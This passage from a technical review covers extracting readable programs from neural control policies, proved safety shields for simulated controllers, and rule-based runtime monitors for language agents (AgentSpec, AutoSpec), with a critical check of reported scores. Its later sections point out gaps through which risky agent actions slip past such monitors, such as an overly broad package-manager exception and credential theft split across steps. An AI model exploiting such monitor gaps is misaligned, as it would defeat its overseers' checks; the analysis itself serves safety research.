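| NDPS program | 108.3 (24%) | 163.3 (40%) | no median lap (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 83.6 (24%) | 110.6 (40%) | no median lap (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 93.7 (4%) | 147.3 (12%) | 256.6 (16%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78.3 (4%) | 109.8 (16%) | 236.0 (36%) |

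The NDPS programs and VIPER trees crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated. PROPEL reduced the crashes considerably, but it started from the hand-written program, which was very slow and never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a neural network instead, it failed on several tracks. Much of its reliability therefore seems to come from the hand-written program.

Other researchers have worked with Karel, a language for controlling a simulated robot in a grid world, which has loops and tests such as whether the square ahead is clear. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) describes a system that solved a maze and a stair-climbing task but produced only a fixed list of actions for a harvesting task that required nested loops. *DiPRL* (2026), a newer method whose language has no loops, has a similar limitation. According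 to the paper, it may settle on a readable but inferior program when the best strategy needs a construct that the language lacks.

Since 2024, several systems have used language models to guide the search, often without a neural policy to imitate. According to *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024), the best previous method for Karel needed tens of millions of program runs, which suggestions from a language model can reduce. Language models are less good at choosing constants, so *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) uses the model to write the controller's structure and a numerical optimizer to set its parameters. The 2018 search also separated these two tasks. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*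 (2026), a language model helps develop programs for the survival game Craftax, but the finished programs run without it.

Larger programs tend to perform better but are harder to read. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which synthesizes scheduling policies, limits programs to a depth of four to keep them readable.

### Why high fidelity does not imply safety

Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 decisions per run, 10 of them at the top of a staircase, where the only safe action is to stop. A neural policy always stops there. One extracted tree matches the policy everywhere except at the staircase, where it drives on. Another tree stops at the staircase but makes 10 harmless mistakes in an empty corridor. Both trees have 99% fidelity, but a robot controlled by the first tree falls down the stairs in every run.

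More generally, if a tree disagrees with the network on a share ε of decisions, and a share d of decisions are dangerous, its error rate in dangerous states can be as high as ε/d, up to a maximum of 100%. In the example, ε and d are both 0.01, so the limit is 100%. Overall fidelity alone guarantees an error rate of at most 1% at the staircase only if it is at least 99.99%.

The possible damage also increases with the length of a run, because one wrong action can lead to states that the network would have avoided. Farooq and Iqbal give a bound for this. If the extracted tree causes an accident with probability p, the network's accident probability is at most

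p + H·ε

where H is the number of steps. Their verified tree had a collision probability of 0.3%, but with 200 steps and ε = 0.021, the bound is about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound provides no information. To guarantee that the network stays below their 1% collision limit, the tree would need a fidelity of about 99.997%.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the tree's 0.3%. Only 7% of the disagreements between the tree and the network occurred when a drone was within two squares of another. This is encouraging only if drones spend more than 7% of their time that close together, since otherwise the tree is less faithful near a collision than elsewhere. The verification is also uncertain. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in modelling the other drones could raise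 the collision probability by as much as 1.68 percentage points. They describe the total as well below the 1% limit, but 1.68 alone exceeds it.

Fidelity is an equally poor predictor of reward. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports that a simple model of a Ms. Pac-Man policy performed badly despite 82.9% fidelity. In another Atari game, RoadRunner, a tree with 54.7% fidelity slightly outperformed the network it imitated.

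Weighting mistakes by lost reward, as VIPER does, helps only if the reward reflects the danger. In Farooq and Iqbal's simulation, a collision loses 1 point and a completed mission earns 100. A tree trained with weights based on that reward could copy the network closely when a drone is about to find a target and less closely when it is about to hit another drone. It is more direct to measure fidelity separately in states that people have identified as dangerous. A proof about a program that replaces or shields the network provides stronger evidence than such measurements.

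### Attempts with language models

Nobody has yet extracted a readable rule that reproduces the decisions of a whole large language model. Researchers have instead worked with small transformers, single parts of a larger model, restricted outputs or recorded behavior.

The most complete extraction is from small transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate these networks into a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's, such as selecting earlier positions and combining information from them. An exact translation exists if the transformer's layer normalization is close enough to linear, but its length grows exponentially with the size of the network. Huang and colleagues therefore remove the parts that barely affect the output and replace learned matrices with simple named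 operations where possible. They accept a program if it matches all of the network's relevant predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

This often produced short programs for tasks such as copying a sequence, finding the most common symbol and matching brackets. It worked only for transformers that could handle longer inputs than those in their training data. As with the email network, extraction depended on the network having learned a simple rule. A 90% match is also far too low for a safety rule, because dangerous decisions may be so rare that they all fall in the other 10%.

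For larger models, the extracted rules describe less. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) finds that simple rules approximate some of a language model's internal features reasonably well, but that others are hard to describe briefly. Even a good description of one feature isn't enough to predict what the model will do. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024), Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues learned probabilistic automata from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, while restricting the text it could generate. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that automata with numerical weights can approximate the kind of transformer used in language models, but its method for testing such automata gives guarantees only for a restricted architecture.

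Other methods ignore the network and learn from an agent's recorded runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small automata from the order of an agent's steps, and uses them to predict the next step and to stop runs that are likely to fail. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort an agent's commands and their results into categories. A second algorithm then learns a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability for each transition.

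Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested this on an agent that carries out security tests, with 20 recorded runs for each of 12 tasks. In one task, the chain showed that when the agent found the information it needed, it kept exploring 70% of the time instead of using the information immediately. They also gave a weaker language model hints based on the chains. With the most effective kind of hint, the model succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts, compared with 3 of 60 without hints, so the chains contained useful information about the tasks. Other kinds of hint made little difference.

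The learner in these methods never runs the agent on a new case to test its current automaton, the step that made Weiss and colleagues' extraction informative. The 20 recorded runs may contain no example of a rare dangerous action, just as random tests missed the wall, and the resulting chain then has no state for that action. The vocabulary limit also applies if the language model puts a harmless command and a destructive one in the same category.

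## Experiments that guard neural policies with programs proved safe

A program extracted from a network can be useful even if it copies the network poorly. If a prover shows that the program alone would keep the system safe, an engineer can leave the network in control and have the program take over only when the network's next action would take the system outside the states that the proof covers. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) used CEGIS to build shields of this kind for 15 simulated control systems.

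### Finding a controller to fall back on

Their main example is a pendulum that a controller must keep upright. Its state consists of its angle η and its angular velocity ω. The engineer supplies the equations of motion, the starting states (both values between −20 and 20) and the unsafe states (either value beyond 90 in either direction), with angles in degrees. The engineer also supplies a sketch of the program:

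return θ₁η + θ₂ω

The synthesizer has to find the numbers θ₁ and θ₂. It starts with both at zero and picks a small random change. It runs the program with the change added and again with it subtracted, then moves the numbers toward the version that scored better. A program loses points for the squared difference between its actions and the network's, and it receives a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. This search produced

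−12.05η − 5.87ω

An engineer can read this formula. When the pendulum leans right and is moving right, both terms are negative, so the controller pushes left.

The formula only has to roughly resemble the network, because the network will still choose most of the actions. But imitating the network helps the search. When Zhu and colleagues limited the action to values between −1 and 1, they could not learn a safe linear formula directly from reward, despite many attempts. They quickly found one when they used the network as a guide.

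### Proving the controller safe

The next step is to find an invariant, which is a set of states that contains all the starting states, excludes the unsafe ones and is never left once entered. Zhu and colleagues describe this set with a polynomial E, called a barrier certificate. A state s belongs to the set if E(s) ≤ 0, and E must meet three conditions:

- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
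- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one time step.

E is zero or less at the start, never increases, and is positive in every unsafe state, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. The proof therefore covers runs of any length. The user chooses the maximum degree of E, and a solver looks for coefficients that meet these conditions.

If the solver finds no such polynomial, the program may still be safe, because a polynomial of higher degree might work. A failed proof therefore doesn't yield a run that ends in an accident. The loop instead uses as its counterexample a starting state that no proof covers yet:

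1. Pick a starting state outside all the invariants found so far.
2. Search for a controller and an invariant that work for the whole set of starting states.
3. If the proof fails, halve the size of the region around the chosen state and search again for that region alone.
4. If the proof succeeds, store the controller with its invariant and return to step 1.

The loop ends when the invariants together cover every starting state. The finished program checks which invariant contains the current state and uses the matching controller.

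### A worked example: the Duffing oscillator

The Duffing oscillator resembles a weight on a spring that becomes stiffer as it stretches. With position x, speed y and control action a, its equations are

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The starting states have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if x or y is below −5 or above 5.

The loop first picked the state x = −0.46, y = −0.36 and found a controller with an invariant that covered only some of the starting states. It then picked x = 2.249, y = 2, which lies outside that invariant, and found a second controller. The two invariants together cover all the starting states, so the loop ended with this program (the conditions are abbreviated here):

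if 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + … + 53.7y² − 680 ≤ 0, return 0.39x − 1.41y

else if 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − … + 40.4y² − 619 ≤ 0, return 0.88x − 2.34y

else abort

At the second state, the first polynomial is about 1,129 and the second is about −164, so the program uses the second controller.

Zhu and colleagues write that neither controller ensures safety from every starting state by itself. For the second controller, this is a limit of the proof and not of the controller. Substituting its formula for a gives

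dy/dt = −2.94y − 0.12x − x³

The quantity y²/2 + 0.06x² + x⁴/4 acts like the oscillator's energy. If time is continuous, it changes at a rate of −2.94y², so it never increases. It is below 12.2 in every starting state and at least 12.5 in every unsafe state, so the oscillator can never become unsafe. One controller and one short condition would therefore have been enough. The loop doesn't search for the shortest program, and it added a second controller because its first proof had a gap.

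### How the shield works

A proof about the program doesn't carry over to the network, so the program and its invariant act as a shield while the network runs. At each time step, the shield uses the equations of motion to predict the state the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the shield replaces it with the program's action, which keeps the system inside.

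This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so the same shield can guard a larger network or a retrained one. But the shield also blocks some harmless actions, because a state outside the invariant isn't necessarily dangerous.

In one test, Zhu and colleagues narrowed the pendulum's limits from 90 to 30 and ran it 1,000 times for 5,000 steps each. The network alone entered the unsafe region 41 times. With a new shield, it never did, and the shield replaced only 414 of the 5 million actions.

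### Results on 15 systems

The same test on all 15 systems produced no failures with the shield in place. In seven of them, including a satellite and a data center's cooling system, the network didn't fail without the shield either, and the shield never intervened. The other eight were more demanding:

| System | Variables | Failures without the shield | Interventions | Added running time | Controllers in the program |
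|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 2 |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 4 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 1 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 1 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 4 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 1 |
| Oscillator with a filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 1 |

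The simulations used the same equations as the proofs, so the absence of failures mainly confirms that the shields work as designed. It is weak evidence of how they would perform on a real car.

The number of interventions depends largely on how good the network is. In the eight-car platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield intervened several times before the cars reached a state the network could handle. In many runs, the oscillator stayed near the safety limit under its network's control. About 74% of the interventions there prevented an unsafe action, and the other roughly 24,000 were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute the unnecessary ones to the penalty for unsafe states, which made the program more cautious and less like the network.

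The program could also control each system alone, but not as well, which is the main reason for keeping the network. On average, the cart-pole took 1,913 steps to settle under the program and 681 under the shielded network, and the self-driving car took 514 and 146 respectively.

### The cost of a more expressive invariant

A polynomial of higher degree can fit the boundary of the safe region more closely, so the shield blocks fewer harmless actions. But the number of possible terms grows quickly. With n variables and degree d, it is the binomial coefficient C(n + d, d). The table combines this count with a separate experiment in which Zhu and colleagues varied the degree.

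| System | Degree | Possible terms | Time to verify | Interventions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2 variables) | 2 | 6 | over 2 hours | – | – |
| | 4 | 15 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.8% |
| | 8 | 45 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.8% |
| Self-driving car (4 variables) | 2 | 15 | over 2 hours | – | – |
| | 4 | 70 | 24.0 s | 128,851 | 7.0% |
| | 8 | 495 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.9% |
| Platoon of 8 cars (16 variables) | 2 | 153 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.4% |
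| | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.2% |
| | 8 | 735,471 | over 2 hours | – | – |

For the pendulum and the self-driving car, a polynomial of degree 2 was too simple, and the solver found no invariant within two hours. Degree 8 was too complex for the platoon. For the self-driving car, raising the degree from 4 to 8 prevented only 4% of the interventions. It also nearly quadrupled the added running time, because the shield evaluates the polynomial at every step.

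The same growth makes the rules hard to read. In the program for the pendulum with the 23° limit, each of the three actions is a single line, such as −17.28η − 10.09ω. The condition for using that action has 13 terms and begins 17,533η⁴ + 13,732η³ω. The pendulum has only two variables, so an engineer can at least plot the region where the condition holds. That isn't possible for the 18-variable oscillator, whose condition can have up to 7,315 terms.

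This matters less than it would without a proof, because a computer can recheck the three conditions. An auditor can then concentrate on the starting states, the unsafe states and the equations of motion, which are all short. But an auditor who wants to know why the shield blocked an action learns only that a long polynomial would have become positive.

### Reliance on a model

The guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are right. The method allows for disturbances, such as the changing curvature of a road, if their limits are known. It also replaces functions such as sines with polynomial approximations.

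If the system changes, the engineer has to synthesize a new shield. Zhu and colleagues tested this with networks that had taken at least 1,500 seconds to train. After they lengthened the cart-pole's pole by 15 centimeters, a new shield took 239 seconds to synthesize and prevented all three failures that occurred without it. After they added an obstacle to the self-driving task, the network alone failed 203 times, and a new shield prevented these failures with 108,320 interventions. The method doesn't detect such changes itself; in each case the engineer knew what had changed and updated the equations or the unsafe states.

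Seven years later, researchers are still working on how to handle new obstacles. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the original certificate where nothing has changed and adjust it only near a new unsafe region. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields automatically, but the user must still supply a symbolic model of the environment and a formal safety property.

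The loop may also fail to finish. If no controller in the sketch works near some starting state, the loop can keep halving the region around that state forever. This didn't happen in any of the 15 systems.

### Revel: a shield during training

Zhu and colleagues add the shield after training, but a network also tries dangerous actions while it is learning, and on a real robot those can cause damage. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, present Revel, which keeps a proved shield in place throughout training and improves it as the network learns. Revel starts with a hand-written safe controller and, like PROPEL, alternates between a program and a network:

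1. It trains a network to imitate the current shield.
2. It improves the network by reinforcement learning while the shield guards it. An action goes ahead only if every state it could lead to, in the worst case, is inside the shield's invariant.
3. It synthesizes a new shield that imitates the improved network, proves it safe and returns to step 1.

The shield divides the possible states into regions with straight boundaries and uses one linear formula in each. To improve it, Revel splits a region in two and fits a new formula on each side. Before the fitting, a prover establishes that a range of formulas close to the current one is safe, and the fitting must stay within that range. Revel repeats this until the formula is close to the network. It never has to verify the network itself, which would be impractical. When Anderson and colleagues tried existing verifiers on their networks, none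 could verify any of them within half an hour.

The experiments compared Revel with two standard training methods, DDPG and CPO, on ten simulated tasks. DDPG's reward included a penalty for unsafe states, and CPO was designed for safe learning. Both broke the safety rule during training on eight of the ten tasks. On the pendulum task, DDPG broke it an average of 92 times per training run and CPO 9,906 times. Revel's proofs rule out such violations as long as the worst-case model is correct.

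Revel stayed safe with little loss in performance. It did about as well as DDPG, or better, on seven tasks. On four tasks it also outperformed a version of itself that never updated the initial shield, and on two of those the margin was wide. In a cruise-control task, where a car must follow another as closely as possible, the car with the fixed shield braked earliest. The car trained with Revel came closer before braking without crashing, while the DDPG and CPO cars hit the car ahead.

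The main drawback was computing time. On eight tasks, Revel spent an average of 87% of its time synthesizing shields. On the slowest task, training the network took 72 minutes and synthesizing the shields took 7.7 hours. Revel also needs a worst-case model of each environment before training starts. Anderson and colleagues wrote these models by hand, and Revel can't correct them from observations.

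### Aegis: a shorter shield with a weaker guarantee

Aegis replaces the long polynomial conditions with a single comparison. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, give this example for a quadcopter with angle η and angular velocity ω, where c is the network's command:

K = −0.48η − 1.29ω

if |c − K| > 0.59, return K; otherwise return c

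The shield computes a safe command K and uses it whenever the network's command differs from K by more than a threshold. Aegis constructs such a shield in four steps:

1. It approximates the system with linear equations, which it obtains by slightly changing the state and the command in a simulator and measuring the effect.
2. It computes a first linear controller with a standard method that weighs deviations from the target against the size of the commands.
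3. It calculates the set of states from which this controller would keep the linear system safe forever. Any starting state outside the set is a counterexample, and Aegis adjusts the controller on these states until the set covers every starting state.
4. It tries out thresholds in simulation, looking for one that leads to no violations and few unnecessary interventions.

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the polynomial shields of Zhu and colleagues on eight systems with two to seven inputs. Without a shield, the networks violated the safety rule in 7.9% of runs. Neither kind of shield allowed a violation in 1,000 runs per system. The averages for the rest were:

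| | Polynomial shields | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions | 473 | 313 |
| Time to synthesize a shield | 337 s | 112 s |

Most of the reduction in interventions came from the two cart-pole versions. For the four-car platoon, interventions fell only from 18 to 17.

The two kinds of shield offer different guarantees. The proof in Aegis covers the linear controller acting alone from the start, but not the network and the controller together. The network may deviate from K by up to the threshold at every step, and these deviations could gradually take the system to a state from which the controller can't recover. The shield wouldn't detect this, because it compares commands and doesn't check whether the next state is inside an invariant.

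In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, systems that kept the verified controller but used a randomly chosen threshold averaged 117 violations per 1,000 runs, compared with 79 for the networks without any shield. The shield's safety therefore depends on a threshold that Aegis has only tested. If a system has zero violations in 1,000 runs, its failure rate under the same conditions is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A stronger guarantee would need a proof that the controller stays safe when something disturbs its commands by up to the threshold.

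Shielding with Aegis also made the systems slower to reach a steady state. The networks alone took an average of 13.3 steps, the shielded networks took 23.6, and the linear controllers took 25.1. Shielding therefore removed most of the networks' speed advantage over the linear controllers, which is surprising because the shields intervened less than once per run on average.

The short formula does make some errors easier to spot. In the paper's pendulum example, the final controller is roughly −1.91η + 0.99ω. The positive second term pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already moving, when a balancing controller should oppose that motion. The cause is an error in the linear model printed with the example, in which the angular velocity changes at a rate equal to the angle, and the angle's rate of change isn't the angular velocity. The mistake may only be in the printed example, but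 a reader would be unlikely to find it in a quartic polynomial.

Aegis also requires the safe states to form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two safe states never passes through an unsafe one. Limits on speed or angle meet this requirement, but two of Revel's tasks don't because their maps have an obstacle in the middle.

### Larger systems

The largest verified shields are limited to linear equations and finite time. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021), the shield is a schedule of linear controllers that can switch every 100 steps. For each step, a program calculates the range of states the system could have reached, given the starting states and the limits on random noise, and checks that none is unsafe. The schedule needs no polynomial conditions because it selects the controller by time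 rather than by state.

This method verified a system with 896 variables in an average of 49 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with 1,792 variables. The polynomial method of Zhu and colleagues found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of the 20 systems that Xiong and Jagannathan used for comparison.

The 896-variable system consists of 32 slightly different copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, and it may be easier to verify than a single machine with 896 interacting variables. The proof covers only 1,000 time steps, and the equations must be linear or have a linear approximation whose error fits within the noise limits. Controllers for systems this large also aren't readable. Even the version with eight helicopters has 224 variables and 48 control inputs, so each of its linear controllers contains 10,752 coefficients.

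### Unknown equations

Other recent work tries to do without a complete model. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the engineer can list every term that might appear in the equations but doesn't know the coefficients. For the Duffing oscillator, the list would have to include x, y and x³. If the measurements contain no noise, one sufficiently varied recorded run determines how the system moves, and a solver can then check a proposed certificate for all states. If the list left out x³, the proof would not apply to the Duffing oscillator.

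The certificate in this method is a neural network, which the CEGIS loop retrains on each counterexample until the solver accepts it or someone stops the loop. Wooding and colleagues also relax the third condition by letting the certificate's value rise by a limited amount for a few steps, as long as it is no higher after k steps than it was at the start. This makes certificates easier to find, and the method worked on three nonlinear systems.

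Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, instead assume a limit on how much the system's behavior can differ between nearby states. Measurements at a finite number of states then limit what the behavior can be at all the states in between. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a related method that takes its measurements on a grid. Grids become impractical as the number of variables grows. With ten values per variable, a system with two variables needs 100 measurements, one with six needs a million, and one with 18 needs 10¹⁸.

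Some of this work also does without the counterexample loop. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a network on whole regions of states instead of single points. When the training error reaches zero, the three conditions hold everywhere, so no separate check is needed. They report that the method scales well as the number of variables increases, though it requires the system's equations to be known.

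*VertexCBF* (2026) learns a neural safety function for systems with up to 13 state variables and six controls, and tests it in many simulations instead of proving it safe. According to the paper, the method may require too much computation for a full model of a humanoid robot.

| Work | Most variables | What the proof covers | Form of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 18 | The shielded network, for runs of any length | Linear actions with polynomial conditions |
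| Xiong and Jagannathan | 896 | The shielded network, for up to 1,000 steps of a linear system | A schedule of linear controllers |
| Shi and colleagues | 7 | The linear controller alone, in a linear approximation | One linear formula and a threshold |
| *VertexCBF* | 13 | Nothing | A neural network |

Programs that are both proved safe and short enough to read in full exist only for systems with a few variables, such as a pendulum or a cart-pole. For larger systems, researchers have kept the proof but given up readability, using a long polynomial, a table of coefficients or another neural network as the rule.

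## Experiments that refine rules for language agents from labelled runs

The shields for pendulums and cars depend on equations that predict the next state. Nobody has such equations for an agent that writes scripts or answers email, so AutoSpec runs the counterexample loop on labelled traces. It starts from rules that experts wrote in a language called AgentSpec.

### AgentSpec: rules that experts write

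Each rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has a trigger event, a check made up of predicates that must all be true, and an enforcement, which is the response. In a rule for payments, the trigger is a transfer, the check is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. Evaluating the predicates takes about 3 milliseconds for a code-writing agent, whose average run lasts 25 seconds.

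Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

- **Code.** RedCode-Exec is a benchmark with 25 categories of risky code and 30 tasks in each. The agent prepared 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). In two categories, the programs turned out not to contain the requested bug. Without those categories, the share is 91%. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.
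- **Household robots.** In SafeAgentBench, a simulated robot receives instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- **Self-driving cars.** Rules from an earlier project prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios.

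One robot rule covered 96 dangerous tasks. It stops the robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rule has a single condition, so an auditor would mostly need to check the list.

Wang and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model, write rules after seeing a tenth of the risky tasks. For code, these rules stopped 87% of the remaining risky cases. The robot results are harder to interpret because the paper gives two different figures for the share of risky cases stopped. It first gives this share as 95.56%, the same as the precision, but it also reports a recall of 70.96%, and recall measures the same share.

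Some of o1's rules were too narrow and others too broad. A rule to protect system configuration covered only the files named in its examples, and a rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant. The first rule needs to be broadened and the second needs an exception. AutoSpec automates both kinds of repair.

Rules also need revision when the tools change. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec rules written for one set of tools caught almost no attacks with another. A rule about sending Slack messages, for example, doesn't apply to a tool that sends email.

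### How AutoSpec revises a rule

AutoSpec needs a set of starting rules, a library of predicates and a collection of labelled traces. The labels apply to whole traces, so nobody has to identify the dangerous event. Each round has four steps:

1. AutoSpec replays every trace through the current rules and collects the false alarms and misses.
2. It passes these errors to ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, along with the predicates that were true at each event. ILASP looks for the shortest combination of predicates that holds in every miss and in no false alarm.
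3. AutoSpec treats the predicates in this combination as nominations. It builds candidate rule sets from them using the four edits in the table below, singly or together.
4. It scores each candidate on all the labelled traces. The highest F1 wins, and ties go to the candidate with higher precision, then fewer remaining errors, then fewer rules. If the winner beats the current rules, it replaces them and a new round begins. Otherwise the loop stops.

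| Edit | Change to the rule | Errors it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | r becomes r ∧ p | False alarms |
| Add an exception | r becomes r ∧ ¬p | False alarms |
| Add a branch | r becomes r ∨ q | Misses |
| Drop a condition | r ∧ p becomes r | Misses |

ILASP tends to suggest predicates that the rules already contain, so AutoSpec gives them less weight in later rounds. The loop also stops when it reaches a target score or a maximum number of rounds.

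### A rule about network calls

Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces. The starting rule blocks every network call. It catches nine of the unsafe traces but also blocks nine safe scripts that run a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. ILASP proposes "is a package manager", and AutoSpec adds it as an exception. Precision rises to 0.75, with three other false alarms remaining.

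The unsafe trace that the rule still misses is a script that steals login credentials. It reaches the network through a separate process, so the predicate for network calls is false. ILASP nominates "reads credentials" and "contacts an external host", and AutoSpec adds them as a branch. The final rule is

(network_call ∧ ¬package_manager) ∨ (reads_credentials ∧ external_host)

A reader can see what each round contributed and can also see that the exception is too broad. It covers every use of a package manager, so the first branch would allow an agent to install a malicious package.

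In Ma and colleagues' more detailed account, the script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the external host at another. An AutoSpec rule tests one event at a time, so the second branch would never fire on the trace it was meant to catch. To catch it, the rule needs a temporal operator, as in LTLf, or a predicate that looks back at earlier events. Ma and colleagues suggest both, but their experiments use no temporal operators.

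### Results on 291 traces

The code dataset has 191 traces, with an average of 1.4 events each. The 91 unsafe traces come from RedCode-Exec, and GPT-5.1-Codex generated the 100 safe ones. The household dataset has 100 traces from SafeAgentBench, with an average of 5.1 events each, and 52 of the traces are unsafe.

Ma and colleagues compared AutoSpec with the experts' AgentSpec rules, a language model that classifies traces after seeing five examples of each class, a version of AutoSpec that ranks predicates by simple coverage statistics instead of using ILASP, and a search that tries random edits.

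| Method | Code: false alarms | Code: misses | Code: F1 | Household: false alarms | Household: misses | Household: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0.698 | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Language-model classifier | 0 | 12 | 0.813 | 9 | 4 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without ILASP | 0 | 26 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 | 0.667 |
| Random edits | 32 | 1 | 0.692 | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 0.980 | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

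The expert rules were too broad for code and too narrow for the robot, and AutoSpec improved both. The robot result is surprising because Wang and colleagues had reported that their rules eliminated every dangerous task in the same benchmark. The results may differ partly because Wang and colleagues counted completed dangerous tasks, whereas Ma and colleagues labelled a trace unsafe if, for example, the robot carried liquid near electronics.

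In the code domain, Ma and colleagues also tested AutoSpec with one part removed at a time, starting each run from a rule that never fired. The full system reached an F1 of 0.98 in four rounds after trying 319 candidates. Limited to one edit at a time, it reached 0.72 after ten rounds. A repair that catches more unsafe traces often causes new false alarms, and AutoSpec may reject it unless a second edit removes the false alarms. Without the procedure that builds branches for the remaining misses, AutoSpec still reached 0.97 but tried 677 candidates.

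Removing ILASP lowered F1 to 0.20, and the paper's claim of a 4.8-fold improvement comes from this comparison. ILASP worked much better than coverage statistics here, but a simple exhaustive search might also work well. The 24 predicates, each required or negated, give only 1,152 possible branches with one or two conditions. The version without ILASP tried 197 candidates in 4.4 seconds, so at that speed it could test all 1,152 in under half a minute. Ma and colleagues didn't compare ILASP with an exhaustive search or with a standard rule learner on the same predicates.

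### Problems with the reported scores

Ma and colleagues describe the scores in the table as held-out results, meaning that they tested AutoSpec on different traces from the ones it learned from. This can't be right for the household robot. The expert rules missed 35 unsafe traces and had a recall of 0.327, so they must have caught 17. That makes 52 in total, as the other household rows also imply, and the whole dataset has only 52 unsafe traces. If the test set contained all of them, AutoSpec had no separate unsafe traces to learn from.

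The code results have a different inconsistency. The precision and recall of all four comparison methods imply 38 unsafe traces. AutoSpec's row has two false alarms, no misses and a precision of 0.960, which requires 48 unsafe traces. With 38, its precision would be 0.950 and its F1 0.974. The difference is small, but it suggests that AutoSpec was scored on a different set of traces than the other methods.

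The paper also reports the same F1 scores, 0.980 and 0.933, as in-sample results, measured on the traces that AutoSpec used to refine its rules. For code, the in-sample run started from the rule that never fired, while the run reported as held-out started from the expert rules. Two different experiments could give the same score to three decimal places, but that is unlikely. The household score is best read as in-sample, and the code score may be too.

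The code result without ILASP is also puzzling. This version scored an F1 of 0.480 on the test traces, below the 0.698 of the expert rules it started from. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but they report the same precision and recall on the training traces as on the test traces, so its training F1 was also 0.480. AutoSpec accepts only edits that raise the training score, so the expert rules must have scored below 0.480 in training, despite their higher test score.

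The safe code traces may also make the task too easy. Ma and colleagues prompted GPT-5.1-Codex for harmless operations that resemble the unsafe categories but "avoid triggering security predicates". AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates, so the prompt partly separated safe and unsafe traces in advance, though the expert rules still raised 31 false alarms. Real users don't avoid these predicates, so their harmless scripts may well trigger more false alarms.

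A separate experiment gives better evidence about new tasks. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the traces to training and tested the rules on the other 30%. F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robot. They give only percentages, but the most likely counts, with rough 95% intervals, are:

| | Code | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe traces caught | 22 of 24 (74% to 98%) | 16 of 18 (67% to 97%) |
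| Safe traces blocked | 0 of 33 (0% to 10%) | 4 of 12 (14% to 61%) |
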